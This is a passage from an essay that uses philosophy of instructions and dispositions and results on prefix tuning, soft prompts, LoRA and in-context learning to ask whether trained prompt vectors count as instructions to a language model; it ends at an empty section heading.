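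Some philosophers ask for even more. Warren Quinn, in *Putting Rationality in its Place* (1993), imagined a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he finds switched off. He doesn't want to hear music or news and sees nothing good in what he does. Quinn doubted that this disposition gives the man any reason to turn on radios. Anyone who agrees will hesitate to say that a model wants to be brief just because its answers are reliably brief.

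Goldstein and Levinstein think it is an open question whether language models have desires. They find the best evidence for desires in coding agents, which break a task into parts, write and test code, and change their plans when something fails. But they point out that the user's prompt sets the agent's goal, so any desires are "parasitic on explicit instructions". Each session also starts with no memory of the last, and small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change behaviour.

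Trained vectors could supply the same goal in every session, without an explicit instruction for the desire to depend on, but this would not show that the model has the goal. Goldstein and Levinstein offer two replies to the problem of instability, and flattery vectors would play a different role under each. The first reply is that each session produces a new agent with its own desires, so the instance playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry. The vectors would then help determine what the new agent wants. The second is that a model may have one stable underlying goal, such as pleasing the user. In that case, the vectors might act more like information about what will please the user, which is closer to an instruction.

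Researchers have not settled what evidence would decide this. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that attempts to find beliefs and desires by looking inside a model are too fragile unless researchers ground them in its behaviour. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes a behavioural test in which researchers tell a model that a certain outcome will follow if it does well at a task, then check whether it works better when the outcome is one it says it prefers. The same test could be run on a model with brevity vectors. If the model solved problems better when success would make another system's answers shorter, that would be hard to explain as a habit of stopping early.

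### An order can leave a disposition behind

A sergeant tells a recruit to salute officers, and the recruit salutes them for the next ten years. He has a disposition to salute because he understood an instruction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory of imperatives that fits this case well. According to this theory, when someone accepts an imperative, it goes onto their "to do list" and can keep affecting what they do.

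A written prompt has a similar effect. While "Be concise" remains in the context, the model tends to give short answers to whatever questions follow, so all three of the developer's methods leave her with a system disposed to be brief. The prompt has this effect partly because instruction tuning trained the model to respond to written requests this way, so the model's ability to take instructions is itself a disposition stored in its weights.

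The question "Instruction or disposition?" is therefore misleading if it implies that the vectors cannot be both. It is better to ask how they produce the disposition. They may do so by being understood, like the sergeant's order, or more like the smaller holes in the salt cellar, which change what comes out without being understood.

Philosophers also distinguish beliefs that someone holds all the time from beliefs that are active at the moment. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that in a language model, the weights might store the standing states, and the activations that a prompt produces might be the momentary ones. A trained prefix doesn't fit neatly into either group. Like a processed prompt, it consists of keys and values, but no prompt produced them, and they stay the same across conversations.

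### Six marks

Six marks help to tell the two apart in practice:

| Mark | Typical of an instruction | Typical of a disposition trained into a model |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Somebody chose it to tell the model something | Training produced it because of its effects |
| Place in the computation | The model attends to it as input | It is part of what processes the input |
| Selecting or adding an ability | It calls on something the model can already do | It can make the model able to do something new |
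| Statable content | A sentence can express what it asks for | People can describe it only through its effects |
| Uptake | It works because the model grasps that it has been told to do something | It works without any such grasp |
| Which thing bears the goal | The goal belongs to whoever gave the instruction | The goal belongs to the model or to a system that includes it |

Each of these marks has exceptions among people. Searle's condition that the hearer be able to do what the speaker asks explains the third mark, since telling someone to speak Finnish doesn't teach them Finnish. But a recipe is a set of instructions, and a person who follows it may learn to make a new dish. A dance teacher who says "Do it like this" has given an instruction that neither she nor her pupil could put fully into words. As for the last mark, a soldier may carry out an order without sharing its purpose, or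 he may come to share it.

Uptake is the mark most closely connected to what an instruction is, and some of the others matter largely as evidence of it. For example, if nobody can state what request the vectors encode, the model is less likely to have understood them as a request, although it might still understand something that people can't read. The question of which thing bears the goal is more independent of uptake. It affects whom to hold responsible for the behaviour even if everyone agrees about how the vectors work.

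### How researchers describe the vectors

Researchers have described trained vectors in ways that seem to conflict. When Li and Liang introduced prefix tuning, they first considered optimizing written instructions, which is hard because a program has to search through discrete words. They proposed instead to "optimize the instruction as continuous word embeddings", and then extended this to training vectors at every layer. They also compare the prefix to "virtual tokens". In this description, the vectors are still an instruction, but one expressed in continuous values instead of words.

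In *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) consider soft prompts "more analogous to constrained fine-tuning than to clever prompting" because people can't read them. They acknowledge that it is tempting to treat soft prompts as prompts, since these sit in front of the input and have the same dimensions as embeddings.

Gupta and colleagues call their trained prefixes a middle path, but they still class prefix tuning as a form of in-context adaptation. They define in-context learning as any adaptation that comes from information in the context and leaves the model's parameters unchanged, which includes unreadable prefixes as well as English text.

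Much of the disagreement arises because researchers use different criteria. Li and Liang start from what a prompt does and where it acts, Patel and colleagues emphasise what people can read, and Gupta and colleagues focus on whether the weights change. None of these descriptions is based on a test of whether the model understands the vectors as a request.

### Training an instruction one step at a time

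Gupta and colleagues also point out that putting written examples before a question is equivalent to prefix tuning with "no optimization". A prefix could contain exactly the keys and values that the model computes for the examples, or for an instruction. So a prefix, like a soft prompt, can start as a written prompt and change gradually during training.

Let the developer run the words "Be concise" through the frozen model and save the resulting keys and values, $K_w$ and $V_w$, at every layer. She uses these as the starting point $P_0$ for prefix tuning and then trains as usual:

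$$P_0=(K_w,V_w),\qquad P_{t+1}=P_t-\eta\,\nabla_P L(P_t)$$

At step zero, $p_\theta(y\mid P_0,x)=p_\theta(y\mid \text{“Be concise”},x)$ for every question $x$ and answer $y$, provided the software keeps the question at the same positions. The words affect later tokens only through their cached keys and values, so the model computes the same thing in both cases. If the written prompt is an instruction, its saved cache seems to be one too.

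After the first training step, the prefix almost certainly no longer matches any written prompt. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are roughly 2.5 billion possible two-token prompts. A two-position prefix in GPT-2 Medium contains 98,304 numbers, and training can adjust each of them by a tiny amount. Written prompts are isolated points in this space, so almost any step produces a prefix that matches none of them.

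But such a step may have almost no effect. If the step size is small, the loss falls by about $\eta\lVert\nabla_P L\rVert^2$. With a step size of 0.001 and a gradient of length 0.5, that is 0.00025, which raises the probability of a correct token from 0.5 to about 0.5001. It would be odd if so small a change turned an instruction into a different kind of thing. People still understand the misspelled instruction "Be concize" and speech over a bad telephone line. Engineers compress KV caches to save memory, which slightly alters the stored numbers, and we still say the model receives its prompt.

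The same reasoning applies at every later step, so no single step seems to turn the prefix from an instruction into something else. But the finished prefix could still be something else, just as a man can go bald even though losing one hair never makes him bald. The thought experiment makes a sharp boundary implausible, but it allows for a large difference between the two ends of the process.

A learned prefix would differ from the written instruction "Be concise" in the way that matters here if it came to work by a different route. Training might strengthen whatever the model already does with "Be concise", or it might find vectors that make the end of an answer more probable and have nothing to do with how the model handles requests. The loss could fall just as smoothly in either case. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to compare what happens inside the model at several points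 during training, or test the intermediate prefixes in situations where an understood request and a higher probability of stopping should have different effects.

Starting from an instruction also doesn't guarantee that the trained prefix will have that instruction's effect. If the developer started from the cache for "Be concise" and successfully trained on long answers, the prefix would produce long answers. A prefix that started from the cache for "elephant", one of Li and Liang's irrelevant starting words, might also end up producing short answers, even though it didn't start from an instruction. In practice, people choose a starting point because it helps training. Gupta and colleagues start from the cached keys and values of worked examples so that the prefix already has the benefit of those examples before training improves it.

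### Prompts that nobody wrote

The developer wrote "Be concise", whereas gradient descent produced the finished prefix. If an instruction needs somebody to give it, this difference might rule out the prefix, but it might also rule out prompts made of ordinary tokens that automatic search produced. Patel and colleagues describe several such search methods. AutoPrompt picks each token in turn, choosing the one that most increases the probability of the right answer. RLPrompt trains a small network to write prompts and rewards it when they work. PEZ comes closest to training a soft prompt. It keeps a set of continuous vectors, computes the gradient at the real tokens nearest to them, and applies that gradient to the vectors, which can then move far enough to select different tokens.

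Patel and colleagues used RLPrompt to find prompts that would make DistilGPT2, a small language model, judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. One prompt, "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly", reached 81% accuracy, where guessing would give about 50%. When they also rewarded more natural text, the search found "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely", and accuracy fell to 71%. Both prompts contain English words in the place where a written instruction would go, but neither is a request to judge a film review, so being made of real tokens isn't enough to make a prompt an instruction.

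On the other hand, a search could in principle return the words "Be concise". The model would then compute the same keys and values, and give the same probabilities to every answer, as if the developer had typed them. A prompt's origin affects what the model does only by affecting which prompt it receives. The origin can therefore determine at most whether anybody gave an instruction, not whether the model has taken the prompt as one.

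Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that models can't plausibly have those intentions. Their argument is about what models produce, but a similar one seems to apply to prompts from a search program, which has no intentions either. A natural reply is that the developer has the intentions, since people often give instructions they didn't compose, for example by putting up a printed sign. A traveller can even make a request by handing over a note in a language she can't read, if someone has told her what it means. The developer is in a weaker position than the traveller, because she knows only that her vectors produced short answers in tests.

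On some other theories, a history of training counts in favour of the vectors. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss the view that an internal state represents something only if a selective process, such as evolution, gave it that function, and they argue that the training of language models qualifies. If this extends to a prefix, gradient descent could give it content. Its function would be to bring about short answers, much as the bee's dance has the function of sending other bees to the flowers. The same origin therefore supports nearly opposite conclusions on this account and on Grice's.

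Where the vectors came from is still some evidence about how they work. A person who writes "Be concise" relies on the model's knowledge of English, so if the prompt works, that knowledge is probably part of the reason. Gradient descent only lowers the loss, so it will find whichever vectors are easier to find, whether the model treats them as a request or they simply make answers end sooner.

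## Whether the trained vectors are input or part of the function

A model attends to a written instruction as input, whereas a disposition trained into the weights is part of the function that processes the input. Soft prompts and prefixes are placed in the context, so they seem to be input. But a sound derivation also shows that a prefix works like a few extra trained layers. The mathematics is correct in both cases, and the difficulty is in inferring from it whether the trained vectors are input or part of the function.

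### The fixed-function argument

Lester and colleagues contrast prompt tuning with adapters. An adapter rewrites activations partway through the network, so it changes the function that acts on the input. Prompt tuning works by "leaving the function fixed and adding new input representations". As an argument for calling the vectors input, this has three premises:

1. A network with frozen weights computes one fixed function of the vectors it receives.
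2. Prompt tuning changes only which vectors the network receives.
3. A change in what a function receives is not a change in the function.

If all three are true, the trained vectors are input and the function is the same as before.

One frozen model can process a batch of requests for different tasks, each with its own soft prompt in front. Lester and colleagues also trained five soft prompts for the same task, ran them side by side on one frozen model and took a majority vote. This scored 91.3 on SuperGLUE, against 90.5 for the average single prompt. Sharing a frozen model in this way fits the view that soft prompts are input, but doesn't establish it, because LoRA updates, which change the weights, can share a model too. If engineers keep the updates separate, software can compute $W_0x$ with the shared weights and then add each request's own $BAx$.

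A more general objection is that anyone can absorb a fixed input into a new function. Let $f(P,x)$ be what the network computes from a soft prompt $P$ and a question $x$. Once the developer has settled on $P$, she can define

$$g_P(x)=f(P,x)$$

which is a function of the question alone. In the same way, multiplication takes two numbers, but fixing one of them at 2 gives the function "double". Users of the developer's service type only $x$, so what they deal with is $g_P$, and training certainly changed that.

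The same trick also works in reverse, on weight updates. A program that runs language models takes a file of weights $\theta$ and a text $x$, and computes $F(\theta,x)$. A LoRA update changes the file but not the program, so by the fixed-function argument it would be input too. The argument gives the intended result only because the function is defined to include the weights.

In their notation, Lester and colleagues treat the trained vectors as both input and part of the function. They write the probability of an answer as $\Pr_{\theta;\theta_P}(Y\mid[P;X])$. The prompt $P$ is to the right of the bar with the user's text $X$, but its numbers, $\theta_P$, are in the subscript beside the weights. They also describe prompt tuning as using a fixed prompt of special tokens and updating only the embeddings of those tokens. Because the embedding table is part of the weights, this description makes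 the special tokens the input and means that training changes a few weights, though the computation is the same as when the vectors themselves are called input.

An input can even specify everything a user would call the function. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, construct a transformer in which a single trained vector fixes the answer to every possible one-token question. If the vocabulary has three tokens, there are 27 ways to assign an answer to each of the three questions, and a prompt of one written token can select at most three of them. One trained vector can select any of the 27, because its entries list the answers. To have question 1 answered with token 3, question 2 with token 1 and question 3 with token 2, the developer supplies $(1, \tfrac13, \tfrac23)$, and the network looks up the right entry. Petrov and colleagues point out that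 real language models don't behave like this. Still, the construction satisfies every premise of the fixed-function argument, and in it the vector determines which answer each question gets, a role we would normally attribute to the weights.

This objection removes an argument for calling the vectors mere input, but it doesn't show that they are a disposition. The developer could also put the words "Be concise" in front of every question and define $g_{\text{Be concise}}(x)$, and the words would still be an instruction. Similarly, an employee who has read the office rules responds to requests differently from one who hasn't. We could describe the two employees as different functions from requests to actions, but the rules would still be rules.

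### Attention with a prefix has the form of an adapter

The opposing argument concerns what happens inside a layer, and it starts from a derivation in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2021).

Take one position in the text and one attention head, which is one of the comparisons that a layer makes in parallel. Let $c_j$ be the unnormalised weight that the position gives to word $j$ of the text, meaning the exponential of the match between query and key before the layer divides by the total. Let $v_j$ be that word's value. Let $p_i$ and $u_i$ be the unnormalised weight and the value for position $i$ of the prefix. The output of attention is the weighted average of all the values:

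$$\frac{\sum_j c_jv_j+\sum_i p_iu_i}{\sum_j c_j+\sum_i p_i}$$

Without the prefix, the output would have been $h=\sum_j c_jv_j/\sum_j c_j$. If the prefix were the only thing to attend to, it would have been $\Delta h=\sum_i p_iu_i/\sum_i p_i$. Let $\lambda$ be the share of attention that goes to the prefix, $\sum_i p_i/(\sum_j c_j+\sum_i p_i)$. The average then splits into two parts:

$$h_{\text{new}}=(1-\lambda)\,h+\lambda\,\Delta h$$

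So the layer computes what it would have computed without the prefix and mixes in a second term. That term depends on the prefix and on the vector $x$ at the current position, which supplies the query, but not on the other words in the text.

Leaving out the scaling factor, He and colleagues write the second term as $\Delta h=\text{softmax}(xW_qK_P^{\top})V_P$, where softmax turns scores into shares and $K_P$ and $V_P$ contain the prefix's keys and values. An adapter computes $f(hW_{\text{down}})W_{\text{up}}$. It reduces a vector to a few numbers, applies a simple non-linear function $f$, and expands the result. In the prefix formula, the keys combined with the frozen query matrix reduce the vector, softmax is the non-linear function, and the values expand the result. A prefix of length five corresponds to an adapter that reduces its vector to five numbers.

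From here the argument is short:

1. An adapter is part of the network's function.
2. A prefix changes the output of attention by mixing in a term with the form of an adapter.
3. Whatever changes the output in that form is part of the function too.

He and colleagues don't draw this conclusion. They were studying which design choices make such methods work, and they list several differences between prefixes and adapters. An adapter adds its term to the original output, while a prefix also multiplies that output by $1-\lambda$, which shrinks it. An adapter usually computes its term from the output of a layer's attention or feed-forward part, while a prefix computes its term in parallel, from the input. Adapters can also be placed after the feed-forward part, which a prefix never changes directly. A prefix acts separately in each head. In GPT-2 Medium a head's output has only 64 numbers, so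 64 prefix positions are enough to push it in any direction, whereas an adapter would have to be 1,024 wide to do that for the layer's whole output.

These differences matter for performance, but the argument's main weakness is that nothing in the derivation depends on the vectors being trained. Every line still holds if we replace $K_P$ and $V_P$ with the cached keys and values of "Be concise" or any other text. If we count the first four words of "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired" as the prefix and the rest as the content, the first four words act on the later ones in the form of an adapter. Once a model begins to answer, the user's question is an adapter for the answer. Petrov and colleagues accept the mathematical side of this and class written prompts as a special case of prefix tuning.

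If having the form of an adapter makes something part of the function, then so is every earlier word of every conversation, and calling something "part of the function" no longer distinguishes a disposition from an instruction. Most people would say the words of a conversation are input. If they are, a prefix can have the form of an adapter and still be input.

An adapter and a trained prefix both stay the same from one text to the next, while a conversation changes. Someone might cite this to liken the prefix to an adapter, but a standing written prompt stays the same too. That argument depends on how long an operator leaves something in place, not on the algebra.

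The derivation also fits some soft prompts better than others. In GPT-2 the extra term does not depend on the user's text at any layer, but in T5's encoder the soft prompt's keys and values depend on that text above the first layer. It would be odd if the same 100 vectors were part of the function in one model and input in the other.

### What a prefix can and cannot change

The formula does show how far a prefix's influence reaches. Suppose the text has two words, with unnormalised weights 3 and 1 and values 2 and 6. (Real values are vectors, but single numbers are enough here.) The developer adds a one-position prefix with weight 4 and value 10.

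| | Weight | Value | Share without prefix | Share with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 3 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Second word | 1 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Prefix | 4 | 10 | none | 0.5 |

Without the prefix, the output is $0.75\times2+0.25\times6=3$. With it, the output is $0.375\times2+0.125\times6+0.5\times10=6.5$. The formula gives the same result, since half the attention goes to the prefix, which puts the output halfway between 3 and 10.

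The output has more than doubled, but the first word still gets three times as much attention as the second. Petrov, Torr and Bibi proved that, within a layer, a prefix multiplies the attention on every word of the content by the same factor, $1-\lambda$, so it can't change the ratios between them. If "tomato" attends mostly to "salad", it will still attend more to "salad" than to the other words under any prefix. The prefix can only pull the output towards the prefix's own value. A longer prefix offers more directions to pull in, at most one per position. But when Petrov and colleagues examined trained prefixes, attention was divided among the prefix positions in nearly the same proportions whatever the text was, so the prefixes made little use of the extra directions.

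Changing the model's weights can have a different effect. For example, a LoRA update to the query matrix might reverse the preference, giving the words attention weights of 1 and 3 and raising the output from 3 to 5. A prefix can match this output on this one text, for instance with value 10 and weight 1.6. But a second text might produce the same original query and attention weights with the two values swapped, so that the first word has value 6 and the second has value 2. The original output is then 5, which the LoRA update lowers to 3 and the prefix raises to about 6.4.

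No other prefix would do better on both texts at once. The query is the same in both, so the prefix mixes the same quantity into both outputs in the same proportion. This can bring the outputs 3 and 5 closer together, but it can't swap them. Swapping them would require $\lambda = 2$, and $\lambda$ can't exceed 1 because it is a share of attention.

This gives Lester and colleagues' claim a precise meaning that survives the earlier objections. Within a layer, the prefix doesn't change the rule the model uses to compare the words of the user's text with one another. This claim is weaker than "the function is fixed", and it doesn't separate input from function either. An adapter placed after attention also leaves that rule unchanged, as does a LoRA update confined to the feed-forward part of the layer, and both are clearly trained into the network.

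The limit also loosens after the first layer, because each layer works on the previous layer's output, which the prefix has already shifted. Let $t_i$ be the first layer's original output at position $i$, $\mu$ the value that the prefix mixes in, and $\alpha_i$ the share of attention it takes there. If we ignore everything in the network except attention, the second layer scores the match between positions $i$ and $j$ as

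$$\big[\alpha_i\mu+(1-\alpha_i)t_i\big]^{\top}H\,\big[\alpha_j\mu+(1-\alpha_j)t_j\big]$$

where $H$ combines the frozen query and key matrices. Again let the vectors be single numbers, and let $H$ be 1. The current position has output −1, and two earlier words have outputs 1 and 2. The scores are −1 and −2, so the first word gets about 2.7 times as much attention as the second. Now add a first-layer prefix with value 5 that takes half the attention everywhere. The three outputs become 2, 3 and 3.5, and the scores become 6 and 7. The second word now gets 2.7 times as much attention as the first. The prefix has reversed the preference without any change to the weights.

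Some of the restriction remains. When we multiply out the brackets, each new term involves the prefix and at most one word of the text. The only term that involves two words of the text is the original one, scaled down. Fine-tuning can change $H$ itself, and so change how every pair of words interacts. Feed-forward layers add further effects, since a constant added to their input can switch parts of them on or off.

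Petrov and colleagues think that prefixes are still much less expressive than fine-tuning, which affects whether a prefix can teach a model a new task. Most of their experiments used small models trained on toy problems, and they leave open how much the limits matter in large ones. Their analysis also concerns vectors before the text, but P-tuning often puts some after it. In a left-to-right model, the keys and values of those later vectors depend on the text in every layer but the first, so the pull no longer has a constant direction.

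### Context as a change in the weights

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer block gives the same output with a context as it would with no context and slightly different weights. This seems to erase the boundary between context and weights.

The proof needs only one observation. Attention passes a vector to the feed-forward part of the block. Call this vector $a$ when the context is absent and $a_C$ when it is present. The feed-forward part begins by multiplying the vector by a matrix $W$. To get the effect of the context without the context, we need a change $\Delta W$ such that $(W+\Delta W)a=Wa_C$. Provided $a$ isn't zero, this one works:

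$$\Delta W=\frac{W(a_C-a)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

Multiplying it by $a$ gives $W(a_C-a)$, which is exactly what was missing. The matrix has rank one, meaning it is a single column times a single row, like the smallest possible LoRA update. Dherin and colleagues also show that, of all matrices that give this product with $a$, it has the smallest sum of squared entries.

Two other papers extend the result towards the models that people use. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) proves it for every position in the text and every block, including blocks with the usual normalisation steps. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2026) covers the designs behind Gemma, Llama, Mistral and other recent families, with small changes to some further parameters.

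Goldwaser and colleagues also tested the equivalence on Gemma 3. They asked it for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from the perspective of a slightly annoyed robot. Then they removed the request, patched the weights and compared the patched model with the original token by token. With 32-bit numbers, the two models chose the same token every time. With less precise 16-bit numbers, agreement fell to 87.5%, but a more stable way of computing the patch brought it back to 100%.

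It is tempting to conclude that a written instruction simply is a temporary disposition in the weights, and that a trained prefix is one too. But the change in the weights is different for each query. Let $W$ leave vectors as they are, and suppose that for one query the context moves $a=(1,0)$ to $a_C=(1,2)$. The formula gives

$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

For another query, the context might move $(0,1)$ to $(3,1)$. The first patch has no effect on $(0,1)$, so this query needs its own patch. Innocenti and Achour find that different positions in the same text also need different patches. Goldwaser and colleagues had to recompute their patch for every token the model wrote, and each time they first ran the original model with the whole context in place.

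The patches are also implicit, as Dherin and colleagues put it. The hardware never computes them when a model reads a prompt in the ordinary way. They belong to a different computation that would have had the same result. The system instead stores the prompt's keys and values from one query to the next. Lewis's account of dispositions requires a property that a thing has before the stimulus arrives and keeps while it responds. A patch that is never computed, and is different for each token, can't be that property. The stored keys and values could be, but we knew about them without the theorem.

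The equivalence is also too general to show whether something in the context is an instruction or a disposition. Goldwaser and colleagues demonstrated it with an image as part of the context. A photograph a user uploads has an equivalent set of weight changes, even though it is neither an instruction nor a disposition of the model.

Researchers can combine the patches into one fixed patch, but it may not reproduce the context's effect on every query. In the example, the sum of the two patches handles both queries correctly. But the vectors have only two entries, so the sum also determines what happens to every other query, whether or not the context would have had that effect. In general, a fixed matrix can exactly match only a limited number of independent cases. Mazzawi, Wunder and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, therefore look for the single patch that comes closest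 to the exact ones over a set of representative examples. Dherin and colleagues tried a similar method on a one-layer model trained on a simple statistical task. As they used more examples, up to 100, the fixed patch came closer to reproducing the context's effect on new queries.

A patch like this is stored in the weights and acts on every input, like a merged LoRA update. If the developer made one from "Be concise", it would count as a disposition because of its place in the computation, even though it began as an instruction. The remaining error would measure how much of the context's effect no fixed change to those weights can reproduce.

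That error depends partly on a technical choice. Some models use linear attention, which doesn't normalize attention scores to add up to one. Dherin and colleagues show that in such a model, a stretch of context changes the output of attention by $Mq$, where $q$ is the query and $M=\sum_i v_ik_i^{\top}$ is the same matrix for every query. The developer could therefore replace a four-position prefix with its matrix $M$ without changing the output. $M$ is built like a LoRA update, with the prefix's values as the columns of $B$ and its keys as the rows of $A$. With ordinary attention, she can't make this replacement exactly. It seems unlikely that this one step in the attention formula determines whether her vectors amount to an instruction.

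### What ordinary text could have produced

In their survey *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) divide adaptation into changing a model's weights, changing its input and changing its activations as it runs. They group soft prompts with LoRA and adapters rather than with written prompts, although they also say that soft prompts leave the weights unmodified. This grouping reflects how people make the vectors more than how the vectors work. It makes sense for an engineer choosing a method, since all three methods need training data and gradient descent.

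A better way to compare the methods is to ask which of the model's internal states ordinary text could have produced. Text can produce only a finite number of them, although for GPT-2's full context of 1,024 tokens that number has about 4,800 digits. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that in standard left-to-right models two different prompts almost surely lead to different final states. They compared prompts billions of times in six models and found no two that led to the same state.

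Each state that text can produce therefore comes from only one text, and Nikolaou and colleagues give a method for recovering that text. Given the states at every position in some layer, the method tries each token in the vocabulary at the first position until one produces the matching state, then repeats this for each later position. If the states came from a soft prompt, the search would almost certainly fail at the first position.

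The closest formal result is about steering, which adds a chosen vector to a model's activations as it runs. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that the resulting states almost surely match none that any text would produce. The squared distance between a steered state and the state that some text produces varies so smoothly with the model's weights that it is either zero for all possible weights or zero only for a negligible set of them. One case in which it isn't zero rules out the first possibility. Even if someone picks the steering vector to force a match at one position, the match almost surely breaks at the next. The proof doesn't cover soft prompts, but a trained vector would need a similar coincidence to land exactly on a state that text can produce.

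An exact match is a very strict test, though, since vectors one tiny training step away from "Be concise" already fail it. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a steered state might come to a natural one. The comparison depends more on how much freedom each method has to depart from what text can do.

Petrov and colleagues rank prefixes above soft prompts and soft prompts above written prompts, as Li and Liang did, because in a left-to-right model each can reproduce everything that the method below it can. In GPT-2 Medium, the four methods compare as follows:

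| Method | What the developer controls | Relation to ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | The choice of token at each position | Text produces these states by definition |
| Soft prompt | 1,024 numbers per position, at the input | The starting vector matches no token, but the frozen layers process it as they would a token's |
| Prefix | 49,152 numbers per position, across all layers | The keys and values need not come from any input vector |
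| LoRA | Matrices that process every position | The user's own words produce different states |

A trained prefix is less like ordinary input than a soft prompt is. When a model processes a token or a soft prompt, it computes the key and the value at each position from the same vector of 1,024 numbers. Prefix tuning sets the 1,024 numbers of the key and the 1,024 of the value independently. Most such pairs could not have come from any single vector, so no input at that position could have produced them. Prefix tuning also sets the keys and values in each layer independently, so a prefix could combine keys and values suited to one request in the third layer with ones suited to a different request in the tenth.

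LoRA comes last in the series because it changes how the model processes the user's text from the first layer. With a prefix, the words of the question keep their original keys and values in the first layer, and the prefix changes these only in later layers. LoRA, as He and colleagues describe it, usually changes the query and value matrices, so each word of the question already has a different query and value in the first layer than in the original model. LoRA doesn't simply extend the series, though, because it adds no positions and there is no reason to think it can reproduce every prefix.

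Greater freedom to set the model's internal state can also widen its range of behaviour. Petrov and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B each of its 32,000 tokens as a one-token prompt and got 24,426 different continuations. By varying a single trained vector, they found 46,812 different ten-token continuations without searching exhaustively. Longer written prompts might well produce many of the same continuations, so even if written prompts can't put the model in a particular state, they may still be able to produce the same behaviour.

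The ranking matters to the developer's question because models learned from text how to respond to requests. If text can produce a state, or one close to it, the model's training gives some reason to expect the model to handle that state as it handles text. That reason is weaker for methods that can move the model further from such states, so it is weaker for a prefix than for a soft prompt. But the ranking describes what each method allows, and a particular case can go against it. For example, "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly" is ordinary text but asks for nothing.

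## Whether the vectors call up an ability or add one

An instruction normally relies on an ability its addressee already has. "Be concise" wouldn't help a model that couldn't write short answers. The trained vectors resemble an instruction in this respect if they only select something the frozen model could already do, but they look more like further training if they give the model an ability it lacked.

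A recipe for a new dish breaks it into steps the cook can already do, such as separating eggs. An instruction can also supply facts, such as where to find the spare key. So the vectors could combine old abilities in a new way, or carry some information, and still resemble an instruction.

Showing that the vectors select among abilities the model already has also does little to prove that they are an instruction. The switch on a fan selects among speeds the fan already has, and nobody thinks it gives the fan an instruction. A LoRA update that makes a model brief may be selecting too. The evidence can therefore count more strongly against the vectors being an instruction than for it, because instructions don't normally add an ability that the model's existing ones don't explain, while either an instruction or something like the fan switch could select.

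### Predicting a coin

To test whether vectors only call up abilities a model already has, researchers need to know what it could do beforehand, which is hard with a model trained on much of the internet. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) used a setup simple enough to calculate the ideal behaviour exactly. They trained a transformer with one attention layer to predict coin flips, using only two tokens, heads and tails. Each training sequence contained 100 flips of one coin, whose bias (its probability of heads) was equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1.

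The best predictor for such sequences is Laplace's rule. After $n$ flips with $h$ heads, it gives the next flip a probability of heads of

$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

Before any flips, the predicted probability of heads is 1/2. After eight heads in ten flips, it is 9/12, or 0.75. Training pushes the network towards these predictions, so it learns to estimate a coin's bias from the flips it has processed.

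Genewein and colleagues then froze the network and used prompts to adapt it to a single coin with a bias of 0.2. This required no new ability, since the training had included coins of every bias. The ideal predictor for this coin predicts 0.2 every time and ignores the flips. The researchers tried all 64 possible sequences of six real tokens as a prompt and also trained a soft prompt of six vectors. Only the soft prompt reached the optimum.

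Laplace's rule shows why. No sequence of six flips gives a prediction of 0.2, since no heads gives 1/8, or 0.125, and one head gives 2/8, or 0.25. Three tails would give exactly 1/5, but if the next flip came up heads, the prediction would jump to 2/6, or 0.33. The prompt has to make the predictor confident as well as correct, and with real flips that takes a long run. After 998 flips with 199 heads, the rule gives 0.2, and one more head raises it only to 0.2008.

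So here the vectors call up an ability that enough ordinary input could also bring out. But they don't seem to do it by imitating a long run of flips. When Genewein and colleagues plotted the transformer's internal states, the soft prompt had put the network into states unlike those that real sequences produce. The network still predicted well from those states, and its predictions were only slightly worse at 200 flips, four times the length used in tuning.

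The extra freedom of the embedding space also mattered. The network codes each token as a pair of numbers, (1, 0) or (0, 1), and then converts the pair into an embedding of 128 numbers. When Genewein and colleagues trained the pairs, allowing any values, performance fell short of the optimum. They reached the optimum only when they trained all 128 numbers directly.

### Two coins at once

The second target was a mixture of two coins, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8. Each sequence came from one of them, with equal probability, and the network had to infer which. Its training had included both kinds of coin, but no prefix method reached the optimum, although the soft prompt improved on the untuned network. Lengthening the prefix from six vectors to 25 was not enough. Full fine-tuning and LoRA both reached the optimum.

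The ideal predictor for the mixture settles on a coin's bias faster than Laplace's rule does. Suppose the first ten flips include eight heads. The odds are then 4,096 to 1 that this is the 0.8 coin, so the ideal prediction is almost exactly 0.8, while Laplace's rule gives 0.75. A prompt of real flips can't make Laplace's rule match the ideal predictor. Three heads and three tails, for example, count as evidence for a fair coin under Laplace's rule, not as a sign that both coins are possible. With that prompt, eight heads in ten flips give only 12/18, or 0.67, which is worse than the prediction without a prompt.

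Genewein and colleagues prove the general point for an ideal predictor that starts out as this one does. Its probability distribution over the bias always has a single peak, which evidence can move or narrow but can't split in two. Their proof covers only prompts made of real tokens, so soft prompts could in principle have escaped the limit, but they didn't in the experiment.

This supports the view that the vectors select an ability the network already has, but it also shows how narrow that selection can be. A person who can estimate a coin's bias could easily follow the instruction "It's either 0.2 or 0.8, so work out which." The vectors did not get the network to do this, because nothing in its training required it to estimate the bias under such a restriction.

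### Sorting and counting

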